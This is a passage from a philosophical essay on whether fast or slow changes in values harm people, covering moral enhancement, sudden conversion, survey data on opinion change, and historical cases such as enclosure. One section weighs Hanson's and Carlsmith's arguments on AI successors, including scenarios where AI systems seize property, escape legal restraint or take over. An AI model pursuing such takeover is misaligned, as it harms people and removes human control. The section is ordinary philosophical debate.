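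The bridge and the button are less alike than this exchange suggests. The walker knows what a bridge is and decides to cross it, whereas most people the button changes did not choose the change and don't know it is coming. So one can approve of crossing the bridge without approving of the button. The bridge also doesn't support gradualism, since a person who can't safely stop halfway has good reason to cross quickly.

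Our unease about a button that makes everyone peaceful overnight seems to come from people's lack of say in the change rather than its speed. Suppose the button instead put something in the water that made everyone peaceful over thirty years, and nobody could resist or reverse the effect. People would end up with the same values as after the overnight change, and they would have had no more say in the matter. If anything, the slow version would be the greater wrong, because each day's change would be so small that people might never find out what had happened to them.

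Schaefer's *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement* distinguishes bringing people's motives into line with what the enhancer thinks is right from helping people work out what is right more reliably, without specifying the answer. The peace button is an extreme case of the first. Suppose a different button, also working overnight, made everyone less prone to panic and better at understanding other people's arguments, but left the question of war to them. Pressing it without asking would still be presumptuous, but if people then decided to make peace, they would have their own reasons for it. Their abilities would have changed just as suddenly, yet they would have a much better claim to call the values they reached their own.

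A defender of the peace button can reply that it would save a great many lives. That may make it right to press, but the peaceful dispositions would still not be anyone's achievement, and people would still have had no say in acquiring them. A person can wrong others to prevent something worse and still owe them an explanation.

### Changing the brain directly

Real techniques that alter the brain raise a more modest version of the same worry. Focquaert and Schermer (2015), in *Moral Enhancement*, ask whether it matters if people become morally better through education and therapy or through drugs and electrical stimulation. They think the important difference is between active methods, which require effort from the person who changes, and passive ones, which work without it. A patient in therapy for anger has to take part, whereas electrodes in her brain would work without her cooperation.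 Therapy is also gradual, so if she starts to feel that she is losing a spontaneity she values, she can keep some changes and reject others, or stop.

Focquaert and Schermer have two worries about passive methods. The first is that the change may be so radical or abrupt that a person can't fit it into the story of her life. The philosopher Marya Schechtman gives the example of a depressed patient whose mood lifts so quickly that one story seems to break off and another to begin. The second is that people may not notice the change, or may deny it. Focquaert and Schermer find this more troubling, because people can't approve or reject a change they don't know about. By contrast, they think abrupt changes can be acceptable if the patient understands and expects them and has support before and after.

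In one case, a patient's failure to notice that he had changed had little to do with the speed of the change. After surgeons implanted electrodes to treat his Parkinson's disease, a 62-year-old man became euphoric and disinhibited. He started a relationship with a married woman, spent heavily on clothes and parties, and took out mortgages to buy several houses. His condition gradually worsened into mania. While the stimulation was on, he denied that he had changed. When his doctors turned it off, he admitted that his judgment had been impaired. He needed the contrast between the two states to see the change, and a slower decline would not have made that contrast easier to see.

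The philosopher Neil Levy rejects the distinction between methods. He defends a parity principle, on which the means of changing a mind are morally irrelevant and only the effect on the agent counts. The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz thinks that means can matter, but in a published comment he doubts that the difference depends on whether the person takes an active part. Watching a film about refugees may change a viewer's opinions with no effort, while someone who takes LSD may spend hours examining how their view of the world has altered. Bublitz also points out that therapy takes a long time and nobody can undo it, whereas a doctor can switch off a brain stimulator in minutes. He suggests that the degree of control people have is what matters. In their reply, Focquaert and Schermer largely agree, but maintain that abrupt or concealed changes are more likely to interfere with reflection.

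Their claim about likelihood is reasonable, and a doctor should take it seriously. It makes abruptness a warning sign. A careful patient can respond by finding out what to expect and asking her friends to tell her what they see. The public also seems to care about the means of moral improvement. In *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement*, Specker, Schermer and Reiner (2017) found that people were more troubled by moral improvement through drugs than by other methods. But drugs differ from other methods in effort, safety and naturalness as well as speed, so we can't tell from this result which of these bothered people.

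### In defence of sudden conversion

Some moral and religious traditions hold that the most important changes have to be sudden. Immanuel Kant, in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), argues that a bad person ranks self-interest above morality, so she does what morality requires only when it suits her. Her conduct can improve for years without changing that ranking, as when a drunkard becomes moderate for his health or a liar becomes truthful to protect his reputation. To become good, she has to reverse the ranking. Kant calls this reversal a revolution in her disposition, since one principle either comes before the other or does not. Her habits and conduct then reform gradually.

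The Chinese Buddhist thinker Zongmi, who died in 841, held that people awaken suddenly to their true nature and then work gradually to free themselves from old habits of thought and desire. He compared this to a baby, who is born with all its limbs but takes years to grow strong, and to the sun, which rises all at once while the frost melts slowly.

Kant and Zongmi both divide a change into a sudden part and a slow part, in a way that fits Callard's account of valuing, though they had very different views about what the sudden part consists of. A person might come to see in a moment that her neighbours matter as much as she does, and need years for her wants and feelings to follow. So there is no single answer to whether she changed quickly or slowly. A gradualist could point out that the slow part gives her many chances to think again. For Kant, though, the new disposition is hers because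 she adopted it freely, not because she had those chances, and for the same reason nobody else could have adopted it for her by pressing a button.

The psychologist and philosopher William James collected accounts of conversion in *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), and thought we should judge conversions by their fruits. If a convert lives better afterwards, the conversion is no worse for having happened in an afternoon or for having a psychological explanation. He also warned against expecting too much, since he thought converts as a group were hard to tell apart from other people. His test is a good answer to anyone who dismisses sudden change as mere emotion. But it can't determine whether values are one's own, because the love of jazz that Elsa got from her cult may have the same effects on her life as Daniel's has on his.

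James also suspected that sudden conversions often follow a long preparation outside the convert's awareness. The researcher Skalski, who has studied such changes more recently, suggests something similar in BYU News, comparing them to water coming to the boil. One participant, an entrepreneur called Kevin, was in "a very dark place" after his businesses failed, and then life took on a new meaning in a moment. If a long preparation is usual, a sudden change may be the visible end of a slow one. But people have no more control over a slow process they are unaware of than over a fast one.

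### People who changed overnight

In *Quantum Change*, the psychologists William Miller and Janet C'de Baca (2001) describe people who believed they had changed suddenly and permanently. They found their subjects by asking in a local newspaper for stories of unexpected transformation, according to the publisher, Guilford Press. They interviewed 55 people, whose experiences had occurred on average eleven years earlier. Some had a sudden insight that seemed to grow out of their lives, and others had a mystical experience in which something outside them seemed to act on them.

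More than four in five said the experience took them completely by surprise. Many had not been looking for any change, and Miller reports in *Featured Research* that nobody claimed to have brought it about. They described going through a one-way door. Almost all saw the experience as a great good, and many were grateful for it. One woman heard a voice tell her that she no longer had to drink, and said she stopped that day and never wanted to drink again. People also recognised parts of their old selves. One was still a nurse, with the same compassion for other people.

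Their priorities changed too. Medical Xpress (2022) reports that what had mattered most to them came to matter less, things they had thought unimportant came to matter more, and the values of both men and women moved away from the stereotypes of their sex. Miller and his colleagues followed up the original participants after ten years. In Spirituality & Health (2012), Miller says that even after twenty years, most people who have changed in this way can recall the date, time and vivid details, and report that the change has lasted.

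These people are a difficult case for Ammann. They did not direct the change, most did not see it coming, and it is hard to see how they could have stopped it. Her criterion counts a lack of control as enough to make a change illegitimate, so it implies that they acquired their new values illegitimately. Yet it would be odd to tell the woman who stopped drinking that her sobriety isn't really hers. Focquaert and Schermer use a different standard, taken from the philosopher David DeGrazia, by which a new trait belongs to a person if she identifies with both the trait and the way it came about. Most of Miller and C'de Baca's subjects seem to meet both conditions.

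But Elsa might pass as well, since after a few years in the cult she may be grateful for everything it did to her. The cult would have made her just as grateful for any other music, so her gratitude proves little. One way to repair both accounts is to say that legitimacy, when it concerns wrongdoing, is about how people treat one another. Elsa has a complaint against the cult, whereas a woman who has a sudden insight on her way to work has nobody to complain about. She can still test the insight against what she knows to judge whether it was a good one.

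The interviews are much weaker evidence that sudden change usually turns out well. People whose transformation wore off in a month had little reason to answer the newspaper request, and Miller and C'de Baca did not compare sudden changers with people who had changed slowly. Nobody had recorded what the participants valued before, so they described their earlier priorities from memory, looking back over a decade, after what they considered the most important event in their lives. People in that position may well make their old selves sound worse than they were. Following them for another ten years can show whether they still tell the same story, but not whether it was accurate. Not everyone would agree with the participants that the results were good. One woman began to feel guilty about living with her boyfriend and ashamed of much of her past. The review *Defining Transformative Experiences*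 treats the claim that such experiences are positive as the most questionable part of psychologists' definitions of them.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by measuring people beforehand. *Effects of psilocybin therapy on personality structure* compared patients' personality scores before treatment with a psychedelic drug and three months after it. Their openness to experience, already slightly above average, rose by 4.9 points, about half a standard deviation, and their neuroticism fell. This is better evidence that a brief experience can have lasting effects, though personality traits are not values and the patients had volunteered for an unusual treatment. *Learning from boundlessness* asked about values, and 23 per cent of participants reported a shift in their purpose and values after psychedelic experiences, but they too were describing past changes from memory.

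### Holding control and understanding fixed

None of this evidence compares a fast change with a slow one that gave people the same control and understanding. We can only imagine such a comparison. Suppose an island offers its people an optional pill that makes them peaceful overnight. Anyone can talk to people who have taken it and try it for a month, after which their old values return. They then decide, with their old values and their memories of the month, whether to take it for good. Even then, they can reverse it later. A quarrelsome woman does all this and takes the pill. Her sister reaches the same values through three years of effort. Is the first woman's love of peace less her own than her sister's?

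It is hard to see why acquiring her values suddenly would make them less her own. She understood what she was choosing better than most aspirants do, and better than anyone who decides to have a first child. Her sister may deserve more admiration for the effort she made, but effort doesn't depend on speed, since a person can make a great effort in a week or very little in three years. Nor does the sister's effort make the values of the woman who took the pill any less her own, just as a man who learned to swim easily is no less able to swim than one who struggled.

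A gradualist might reply that we can't change the speed while holding control fixed. The right to reverse the pill is worth little if the woman will no longer want to use it once the pill has worked. Someone who changes slowly can object while she still has most of her old values and has begun to see what the new ones are like. The trial month in the example matters so much because it lets her experience the new values and then judge them once she no longer holds them. Without the trial, an overnight change would give her no chance to do both.

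This shows that control takes some time, but not that more time is always better. Suppose she takes the pill in ten weekly doses, each changing her a little, and a friend asks her before every dose whether she wants to continue. If a week is long enough for her to notice what has changed and decide, taking one dose a year would give her no more control. If she can learn what peaceableness is like only by living through a bad harvest or a dispute over a boundary wall, a week is too short, and she should wait until she has been through one. How slowly she should go depends on how long it takes her to learn what she needs to know and act on it. If a person already has that knowledge, her values can change overnight and still be her own.

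## From persons to societies: generations that overlap

The slow island can lose its old values as new generations replace older ones, without any islander giving them up. Arguments about a sudden change in one person may therefore not apply to a whole society.

Parfit compares the survival of a person to that of a nation, an analogy he traces to David Hume (Parfit, 1982). A nation survives as long as certain things continue, such as a people and a political system. The Norman Conquest weakened these continuities in England, and Parfit thinks that whether the same nation survived is another empty question. We can call Anglo-Saxon and medieval England successive nations if that describes the history better, just as the Russian's wife can call her cynical husband a later self.

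If the analogy between persons and societies holds, so does the objection that slow change only spreads the same loss over more years. But the analogy is weaker when we ask who bears that loss. A woman can dread waking up with new values, but any dread about an island's change is felt by its islanders, who may all be alive and well after the caste society is gone. Parfit warns that two relations can have the same form and still differ morally. For example, it may make sense to think that we inherit our parents' commitments, but perhaps not that we deserve punishment for all their crimes.

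Generational replacement also changes a society's values without changing any individual's. A grandmother may believe in caste until she dies, while her granddaughter grows up thinking of her neighbours as equals and never believes in it. Worries about whether a person survives a change of values, or whether the new values are their own, therefore arise mainly when adults change their minds.

### How often adults change their minds

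In 1972 more than 40 per cent of American adults supported laws against interracial marriage. Thirty years later so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, dropped the question. Either many people changed their minds or those who supported such laws died. Researchers can't determine which from national percentages alone; they have to question the same people repeatedly.

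Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, did this with 183 questions from the survey. Between 2006 and 2014, its interviewers asked groups of adults the same questions three times, at two-year intervals. If people change their minds for good, their second answer should predict their third better than their first does. If they have settled views and only waver from time to time, the first two answers should predict the third equally well. Kiley and Vaisey's model of the expected third answer allows for both:

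E(y₃) = α + β[φy₂ + (1 − φ)y₁]

Here y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the three answers, α is a constant, and β measures how well the earlier answers predict the last one. The important number, φ, is 0.5 if views are settled and approaches 1 if changes last.

For most questions φ was between 0.5 and 0.6, and 75 questions, about 40 per cent of the total, showed no evidence of lasting change at all. When asked a second time whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer. If they were only wavering, about 129 should have repeated the new answer the third time, but 147 did. The difference is about 18 people, fewer than one in a hundred of those asked, who seem to have changed their minds for good. The proportion was similarly small on most questions and never above 5 per cent.

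These figures probably understate how much adults change, because careless answers look like wavering and the constant α absorbs any shift that moves everyone equally in the same direction. Small changes can also accumulate. If a different 1 per cent of people changed their minds every two years, always in the same direction, 15 per cent would have done so after thirty years. Still, Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, applied another method to more than 500 questions and found even stronger evidence that most answers reflect views settled before adulthood. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) reports strong evidence that people do change lastingly over their lives, but the changes are small compared with the differences between people.

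Over long periods, a society's views can therefore change mainly because younger generations replace older ones. The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* (2019) gives an example. In 1972, 42 per cent of Americans wanted to ban communist books from public libraries, including 55 per cent of those aged 45 or over and 25 per cent of those aged 26 or under. By 2019 only a quarter of Americans wanted a ban, though views within each of these generations had hardly moved in 47 years.

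### Same-sex marriage

By contrast, Kiley and Vaisey found evidence that individuals' views had changed lastingly on all six of their questions about gay rights. Opinion on legalising marijuana also changed a lot in those years, but they attribute that shift mainly to younger generations replacing older ones.

Support for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27 per cent of American adults in 1996 to 71 per cent in 2022, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026). Generational replacement is too slow to explain most of that rise. Gallup's 2025 poll found support at 79 per cent among people aged 18 to 34 and 60 per cent among those aged 55 and over, as reported in The Christian Post's *Republicans' support for same-sex marriage drops ahead of 10th anniversary of Obergefell* (2025). Everyone in the older group was at least 26 in 1996, when about a quarter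 of all adults were in favour, so many of them must have changed their minds.

Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, estimated how much each process contributed. They used the survey's question about sexual relations between adults of the same sex. The share of people who answered "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8 per cent in 1973 to 58.3 per cent in 2018. Change within generations accounted for about 58 per cent of the rise and replacement for 37 per cent. After 2002, change within generations accounted for 79 per cent of the rise.

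Their results for the earliest years show why a national average can be misleading. Between 1973 and 1991, replacement added 4.8 percentage points to acceptance, while change within generations subtracted 4.6. National opinion hardly moved, although each new generation was more accepting than the last and people were becoming less accepting over time. Young and old people may therefore be growing apart even when the average is stable.

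Changes of mind can also be reversed. In Gallup's latest poll, from May 2026, support for same-sex marriage was 65 per cent. Among Republicans it had fallen from 55 per cent in 2022 to 37 per cent, while among Democrats it had stayed at 87 per cent. Deaths and young people reaching voting age could not have produced so large a fall in four years, though some supporters may have stopped calling themselves Republicans. Whether or not the fall was a backlash against legal change, it suggests that views changed quickly by persuasion can also change back quickly. Values that spread through generational replacement may be harder to reverse, if people tend to keep the views they grew up with.

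### Hanson's argument from overlapping lives

If adults mostly keep the values they grew up with, faster change will leave them further from the young. This is the basis of an argument that Hanson makes in his 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion* and again in a later post, *AI is Acceleration*. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Human values are plastic, and culture now changes them more than genes do.
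2. They have changed faster when human capacities grew faster.
3. Growth in capacities has sped up, in jumps from primates to humans to farmers to industry, and will speed up much further.
4. Lives are not getting shorter.
5. So people will see more change in values within a lifetime, and will live alongside younger, more powerful people whose values they reject.
6. It makes little difference whether these successors are people or machines.

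Hanson concludes that most worries about AI are really worries about the future, which AI may merely bring sooner. He points out that descendants have always grown more powerful than their living ancestors, changed values their ancestors approved of, and won most of the resulting conflicts. Even so, ancestors usually made great sacrifices so that their descendants could prosper.

The second premise may hold over thousands of years and still be a poor guide to particular values. Support for banning communist books fell by about 17 percentage points in 47 years, while support for same-sex marriage rose by 44 points in 26. Both changes took place in the same country during overlapping years, so the rate of economic growth can't explain why one was nearly five times as fast as the other.

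The fifth step also assumes that older people will not adopt the values of the young. Survey evidence supports this on most subjects. But a majority of older people eventually came to support same-sex marriage, so a rapid change in values can include older people too.

### Value totalitarians

In the article Hanson was commenting on, Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted the world to slow AI progress until researchers could build systems with stable and desirable goals. Hanson calls people who want this "value totalitarians". He compares them to political totalitarians, who control social institutions in detail to prevent unwanted political change. Value totalitarians, he says, would control everything related to values in the same way and sacrifice growth until they were sure of their control.

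Hanson doubts that this is possible. Every team building AI would have to agree to use good values, or the first team to succeed would have to use them and then stop all the others. Stopping the others would take an alarming concentration of power. He adds that we teach children our values but are revolted by the thought of children who can no longer question what they have learned. Still, he admits that value totalitarianism is one response worth considering.

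The writer who reposted Hanson's comment is confident that Muehlhauser and Salamon would reject this description of their position. The label also fits some ways of slowing change much better than others. It fits a ban on teaching against caste, which is an attempt by an island's people to decide what their descendants will value. It doesn't fit a rule that lets the island's assembly repeal only one caste rule a year, since the island will still reach equality if people keep voting for it. Enforcing that limit still takes power, because an impatient majority may want to repeal all the rules at once, but nobody has to choose the final values in advance.

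### Are AI systems like descendants?

The same writer argues that calling AI systems our descendants doesn't tell us how to treat them. Someone could call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our child, but we would not raise it like a child. The people who build an AI system also can't avoid influencing its values by declining to choose them, because their other choices will also determine what it is like.

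One reader objects that human generations have disagreed only within fairly narrow limits, over questions such as which god to worship or which enemies to kill, whereas an AI system might aim to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computing material. The reader adds that human descendants have rarely had both the power and the wish to exterminate their ancestors, and suspects that value totalitarianism would be much more popular if they had.

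Hanson expects AI systems to be less alien than this. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's argument in an essay, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone or seize property, and to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson, on this reading, thinks neither is more likely and concludes that the extra fear is an arbitrary preference for one's own group.

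The second step depends partly on AI systems being similar to us. Hanson thinks they will have to fit into social roles made for humans, and that laws and social incentives will restrain them as they restrain people. Carlsmith replies that a system can fit into the human economy without having human values. He also doubts that laws protecting humans would still bind AI systems that held most of the hard power. A reader of Carlsmith's essay defends Hanson, arguing that AI systems may not unite against us, just as clever people could perhaps defeat everyone else if they banded together but don't think of themselves as a side. This makes a united takeover less likely, but it is less reassuring about a conflict among AI systems in which humans are in the way.

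The second step also depends on future humans being more different from us than we expect, and Carlsmith finds this part more interesting. Hanson thinks that values have changed mainly through competition, accident and economic change, and little through reflection. If they keep changing this way until our descendants' world would horrify us even with a full understanding of it, that looks like a reason to want more control over the future, but Hanson wants less.

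Hanson notes that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not make us more like them. Carlsmith answers that this proves little, since even beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad that nobody had prevented them from existing. He thinks we should ask whether the Greeks would be glad. If someone explained to Aristotle why slavery is wrong, and he came to agree, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson can't easily argue this way, because he denies that reason had much to do with the change in values.

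There is some evidence that reasons can play a part even in fast change. The Society Pages' *Same Sex Different Attitudes* describes a 2013 Pew poll in which people explained why they had changed their minds about same-sex marriage. About a third said it was because they knew someone who was gay, and a quarter mentioned getting older, becoming more open and thinking about the issue more. People are not always good judges of why they changed their minds, and the poll doesn't show whether enough reflection would bring everyone to the same values. But a person who reconsiders a rule after meeting somebody it hurts has a reason beyond economic change.

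Carlsmith shares some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling what later people value, but he thinks influencing who comes to exist differs from brainwashing. If someone diverts a rolling boulder from a button that would create one person towards a button that would create another, they haven't tampered with the first person's mind.

Much of this dispute concerns bad outcomes. If our successors would kill us or make the world worthless, slower change would only postpone the disaster. If the outcome is good, the relevant part of Hanson's argument is that fast change makes people live among others whose values they reject.

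### How much disagreement people live with

A simple model can show how pace affects this. Suppose there are two islands where 100 people turn 20 every year, everyone dies at 80, and nobody's values change after 20. On the slow island, the values of each year's new adults move steadily from caste to equality over 120 years. On the fast island, the same shift takes five years, and the rest of the population catches up only as older people die. Each year, an adult who rejects everything the newest adults believe about caste adds one unit of disagreement, an adult who rejects half of it adds half a unit, and so on.

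| | Slow island | Fast island |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who live with some disagreement | 18,000 | 6,500 |
| Total units of disagreement | 180,000 | 180,000 |
| Average per person | 10 | 28 |
| Most for any one person | 15 | 57.5 |

The total is the same at any pace because it depends on how many years the old lag behind the young. An islander of 50 has the values that new adults had 30 years earlier, so fifty-year-olds reach each stage of the change 30 years after twenty-year-olds do, whether the change takes five years or 120. The average lag among the island's 6,000 adults is 30 years, which gives a total of 180,000 units.

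Slow change therefore spreads disagreement over more people without reducing it. A gradualist must also claim, plausibly, that a large disagreement is worse for one person than several small ones are for several people. A grandmother who objects to one new marriage custom can still enjoy the wedding, whereas one who rejects everything her grandchildren believe about rank may not attend. Old people on the fast island have one another for company, though, since nearly all grew up with the same rules, while an old woman on the slow island may disagree with both her grandchildren and her own parents.

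Hanson's forecast differs from the island comparison because he expects change to continue at the faster rate. Each century would then contain more total change and more disagreement. Longer lives would add to that disagreement, because the old would lag further behind the young. But this is an objection to the amount of change as well as to its speed.

The model also assumes that nobody can persuade the old. If adults change their minds, total disagreement falls, and it falls most when they change early. On the fast island as first described, most adults sincerely come to value equality within five years, so few people spend decades among neighbours whose values they reject. Fast change seems most divisive when the young change quickly and the old do not change at all.

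### What the dead do not see

Suppose two priests are 60 when their islands start to change. The priest on the slow island dies at 80, with only a sixth of the change complete, and never sees a low-born man lead the prayers in his temple. The priest on the fast island sees this at 65. Caste disappears from both temples in the end, but on the slow island most of the people who would hate that outcome die before it arrives. This makes slow change kinder only if having his values overturned is less bad for a priest once he is dead, and it isn't obvious why it would be.

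One answer is that something can be bad for a person only if it affects his experience, so nothing that happens to the temple after the first priest dies can harm him. But suppose the fast island moves its old priests to a walled quarter, where actors pretend that the caste system still exists. The priests die content. If experience were all that mattered, this would be as good for them as slow change, yet it seems that the actors have cheated them of something. A better answer draws on Epicurus, who held that death is nothing to us because we no longer exist when it comes. On this view, the deception can be bad for the living priests even if they never notice it, but nothing can be bad for a priest who no longer exists.

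People who think the dead have interests usually start from the idea that a life can go better or worse depending on whether what the person cared about comes about. Suppose the first priest spent forty years raising money for a temple that would uphold caste for ever. When the islanders later open it to everyone, they frustrate the purpose of much of his life. He no longer exists by then, so it may seem odd to say that they harm him. One reply is that the later event makes it true that he was working in vain while he was alive, although nobody could have known it then. If so, his project still fails when change is slow, and the only benefit of delay to him is more years of the system he wanted.

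Promises give this view some support. Parfit says that if we promised someone who is now dead that we would help his children, nobody can release us from that commitment. We ordinarily think we owe this help partly to the dead man. An Epicurean can explain the duty differently, since the living benefit from trusting that promises made to them will be kept after they die. That explains why the practice is useful, but it doesn't capture the thought of someone who keeps a promise nobody else knows about for her dead friend's sake.

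The case for slow change is stronger if we distinguish what people want for their own lives from what they want for the world. A priest may want to keep the rules of purity in his own house until he dies. If he does, later changes can't undo it. He may also want the rules to last forever, and dying before they change does nothing to fulfil that wish. Slow change can therefore help people live whole lives by their own values, even if their interests survive death. But a fast reform could give the priest much of the same benefit by letting him go on eating alone.

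His wish to keep his neighbours in their place is harder to defend. If the end state is good, perhaps frustrating that wish does not count as a harm, though his distress still does. If the wish does count, and counts equally after death, then so do the wishes of every earlier believer in caste. These dead believers would far outnumber the living islanders who want equality, and few people think the dead should have a veto. Giving the wish no weight avoids this result, but it leaves little reason, beyond his distress and the disruption to his life, to think that the second priest was worse off.

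The dead do not see how their society changes, but this counts against slow change as well as for it. On the slow island, death may spare the priest the sight of an equality he would have hated, but a low-born woman who longed for equality may also die before it comes.

Death also ends the priest's chance to reconsider. We can ask whether he would have accepted equality on reflection, as Carlsmith asks of Aristotle, but he can no longer reflect. The priest who lives through a fast change may remain bitter or come to approve, as many older Americans came to approve of same-sex marriage. If the priest who died would also have come to approve, he avoided some distress by dying early but missed the chance to welcome the change.

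## The harm of change that outruns adjustment

The priest who lives through the fast island's reform has to decide what he thinks of it, but he also has to find another way to earn a living, learn to talk to people he used to ignore, and work out which of his old habits now offend. His neighbours have similar things to learn, even if they welcomed the reform. Adjusting takes time, so a gradualist can argue that a change harms people when it comes faster than they can adjust.

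### The English enclosures

The best-known version of this argument comes from economic history. In Tudor England, landlords fenced off common land and turned ploughed fields into sheep pasture because wool paid better than crops. Villagers lost their houses and work, and there was less food to buy locally. The Tudor and early Stuart kings passed laws against this enclosure, but nineteenth-century historians thought the laws futile because enclosure went ahead anyway.

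Polanyi (1944), in *The Great Transformation*, replied that the laws succeeded if they slowed enclosure. He agreed that enclosure was part of economic progress, since the wool trade led to the cotton industry. But he thought that without the Crown's intervention it might have happened so fast that it ruined the country. Displaced villagers needed time to find other work before they lost their health, their savings and their ties to one another. The net effect therefore depended on "the time-rate of change compared with the time-rate of adjustment". Law & Liberty's *Polanyi Among the Postliberals* points out that this is close to a mathematical model and does not make Polanyi an enemy of change.

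The principle is more convincing than the history. Polanyi himself says the laws never seriously obstructed enclosure. Landlords got their own servants onto the juries, and could sometimes escape a penalty by ploughing a single furrow across a field. Laws this easy to evade may not have slowed enclosure much. The Crown also gave relief to people displaced by enclosure, so even if England was spared the worst, we can't tell how much the slower pace helped. Anne Mayhew's *Markets to Market to Protection* identifies major errors elsewhere in Polanyi's book, particularly about the United States, but they don't affect the comparison of rates.

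Some of the harm Polanyi feared would have made England permanently poorer, which would be an objection to the outcome of fast enclosure. But another part of his argument passes the same-destination test. If fast and slow enclosure had produced the same prosperous country by 1700, and more families had gone hungry during the fast one, that would still count against speed.

But enclosure changed how people used land, not necessarily what they valued. To apply the argument to the islands, we need something that can lag behind a change of values, and habits are a good candidate. An islander may sincerely care about her low-born neighbours and still give them orders when she means to ask a favour. She may not know how to run a house without servants, or how to find her daughter a husband when rank no longer matters. Until her habits catch up, she will keep following rules she no longer believes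 in or fail to act on her new values.

### A model of the gap

A simple model shows when speed makes this worse. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured any of the quantities in it. Suppose that a society's values move a distance D at a constant speed over T years. Let G be the gap between people's habits and the new values, and suppose that each year people close a fraction a of whatever gap remains. During the change,

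dG/dt = D/T − aG

The first term is the rate at which the change opens the gap, and the second is the rate at which people close it. After T years only the second term is left, so the gap shrinks towards zero.

The change opens a total gap of D, and people eventually close all of it. They close it at the rate aG, so a times the gap summed over time must equal D. The summed gap is therefore D/a, which does not depend on T. A faster change produces a larger gap, but the gap closes sooner. If harm is proportional to the gap, speed makes no difference to the total harm, just as it made no difference to the total disagreement between generations.

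Speed does matter if large gaps do disproportionate harm. Suppose that the harm in each year is the square of the gap, so that a gap twice as large does four times as much harm. The total harm is then

(D²/a) × (x − 1 + e⁻ˣ)/x², where x = aT

With D = 100 and a = 0.1, people close half of any remaining gap in about seven years, and the results are as follows.

| Length of the change | Largest gap | Gap summed over time | Total harm |
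|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 100 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| 5 years (fast island) | 79 | 1,000 | 42,600 |
| 10 years | 63 | 1,000 | 36,800 |
| 50 years | 20 | 1,000 | 16,000 |
| 120 years (slow island) | 8 | 1,000 | 7,600 |

On these assumptions, the fast island suffers more than five times as much harm as the slow one. The harm depends on how T compares with the time people take to adjust. Stretching an instant change over five years prevents only about 15 per cent of the harm, because people need much longer than that to adjust.

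The argument therefore depends on whether large gaps do disproportionate harm. They often do in the case of livelihoods. A family can get through one bad season on its savings, but after three it may have to sell its tools, and then it can't recover even when work returns. Polanyi's worry that villagers would be damaged beyond repair concerns this kind of threshold.

Other harms may not grow with the gap. A hostess who doesn't know whether to seat a low-born guest beside her may be about as embarrassed by one uncertain rule as by ten. If every gap larger than 5 does the same harm, the fast island has 32 years of harm and the slow island has 116, so the fast island does better. People who prefer to pull off a plaster quickly are making a similar judgment about pain.

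The model also assumes that people adjust at the same rate, a, however fast things change. Polanyi's successors have doubted this. In a foreword to Polanyi's book, the economist Joseph Stiglitz says rapid change destroys old ways of coping before people have developed new ones. If he is right, fast change lowers a as well as opening a larger gap, so the total also depends on speed. But urgency can also make people learn faster. An emigrant who has to buy food in a new language usually learns it sooner than someone who takes a weekly class at home.

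### Sudden good fortune

People who gain from a change also have to adjust to it. The sociologist Émile Durkheim argued in *Suicide* (1897) that sudden good fortune can be as dangerous as disaster. He found that suicides rose both in financial crises and in good times. In Vienna they rose from 141 in 1872 to 216 in 1874, after a crash. Italian industry and wages grew quickly after the country's unification in 1870, while the suicide rate rose from 29 per million in the late 1860s to 40.6 in 1877. During the seven months of the Paris exposition of 1889, there were 567 suicides in the city, compared with 517 in the same months of the previous year. In the other five months the number fell slightly.

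Durkheim's explanation was that human wants have no natural limit. People are content only if they have some sense of what a person in their position can reasonably hope for, and they get this from society. A labourer and a clerk each know roughly what a good life would be for someone like them. When fortunes suddenly rise or fall, these expectations no longer fit, and a society takes time to settle on new ones. Durkheim called the condition in between anomie.

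This applies to the fast island. A low-born man who used to hope for a dry hut and a kind master can now hope for anything. That is a great improvement, but he may have no idea whether he is doing well, and his parents can't tell him.

Durkheim's evidence is weaker than his explanation. An exposition fills a city with visitors, so suicides may rise without anyone being more likely to commit suicide. His most dramatic figure is a 90 per cent rise in Prussia, which he attributes to victory over France and the boom that followed. But the rise runs from 1875 to 1886, so it begins just after the financial crisis that he says raised suicides in Frankfurt. The Italian figures are harder to dismiss, but suicides there rose by another 28 per cent between 1877 and 1889. That does not look much like recovery from a shock, unless continued growth kept upsetting people's expectations.

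Successful surgery can end years of epileptic seizures in a day, yet some patients find life afterwards unexpectedly hard, a problem clinicians call the burden of normality. A man who could never drive or keep a job now has no excuse, in his family's eyes or his own, for not doing both. After years of looking after him, his wife may not know what to do instead. He can be glad of the cure and still miss the allowances people used to make for him.

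These patients show that people who benefit from a change may have a great deal to adjust to. They don't show that a gradual cure would be better, because a patient whose seizures faded over ten years would have more time to get used to good health but would also have more seizures. The operation is also only an analogy to value change, since it changes a patient's health and not, at least directly, what he cares about.

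### Not knowing what one owes

People in a changing society may also be unsure what they ought to do. In *Disruptive Innovation and Moral Uncertainty*, Nickel (2020) considers whether this uncertainty is itself a harm, apart from the psychological discomfort it causes. His main example, taken from Robert Baker, is the mechanical ventilator. By the 1960s, ventilators could keep a patient's heart and lungs working indefinitely when the brain had almost or entirely stopped. Doctors had sworn to do everything in their power for the sick. Neither they nor the patients' families knew whether switching off the machine was killing, whether it was time to mourn, or whether it was acceptable to transplant the patient's organs.

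On what Nickel calls the harm account, people in this position are worse off because they don't know their own obligations or anyone else's. They can't reliably act well, and they can't tell what to expect of others or when to blame them. They would be worse off even if they didn't mind uncertainty.

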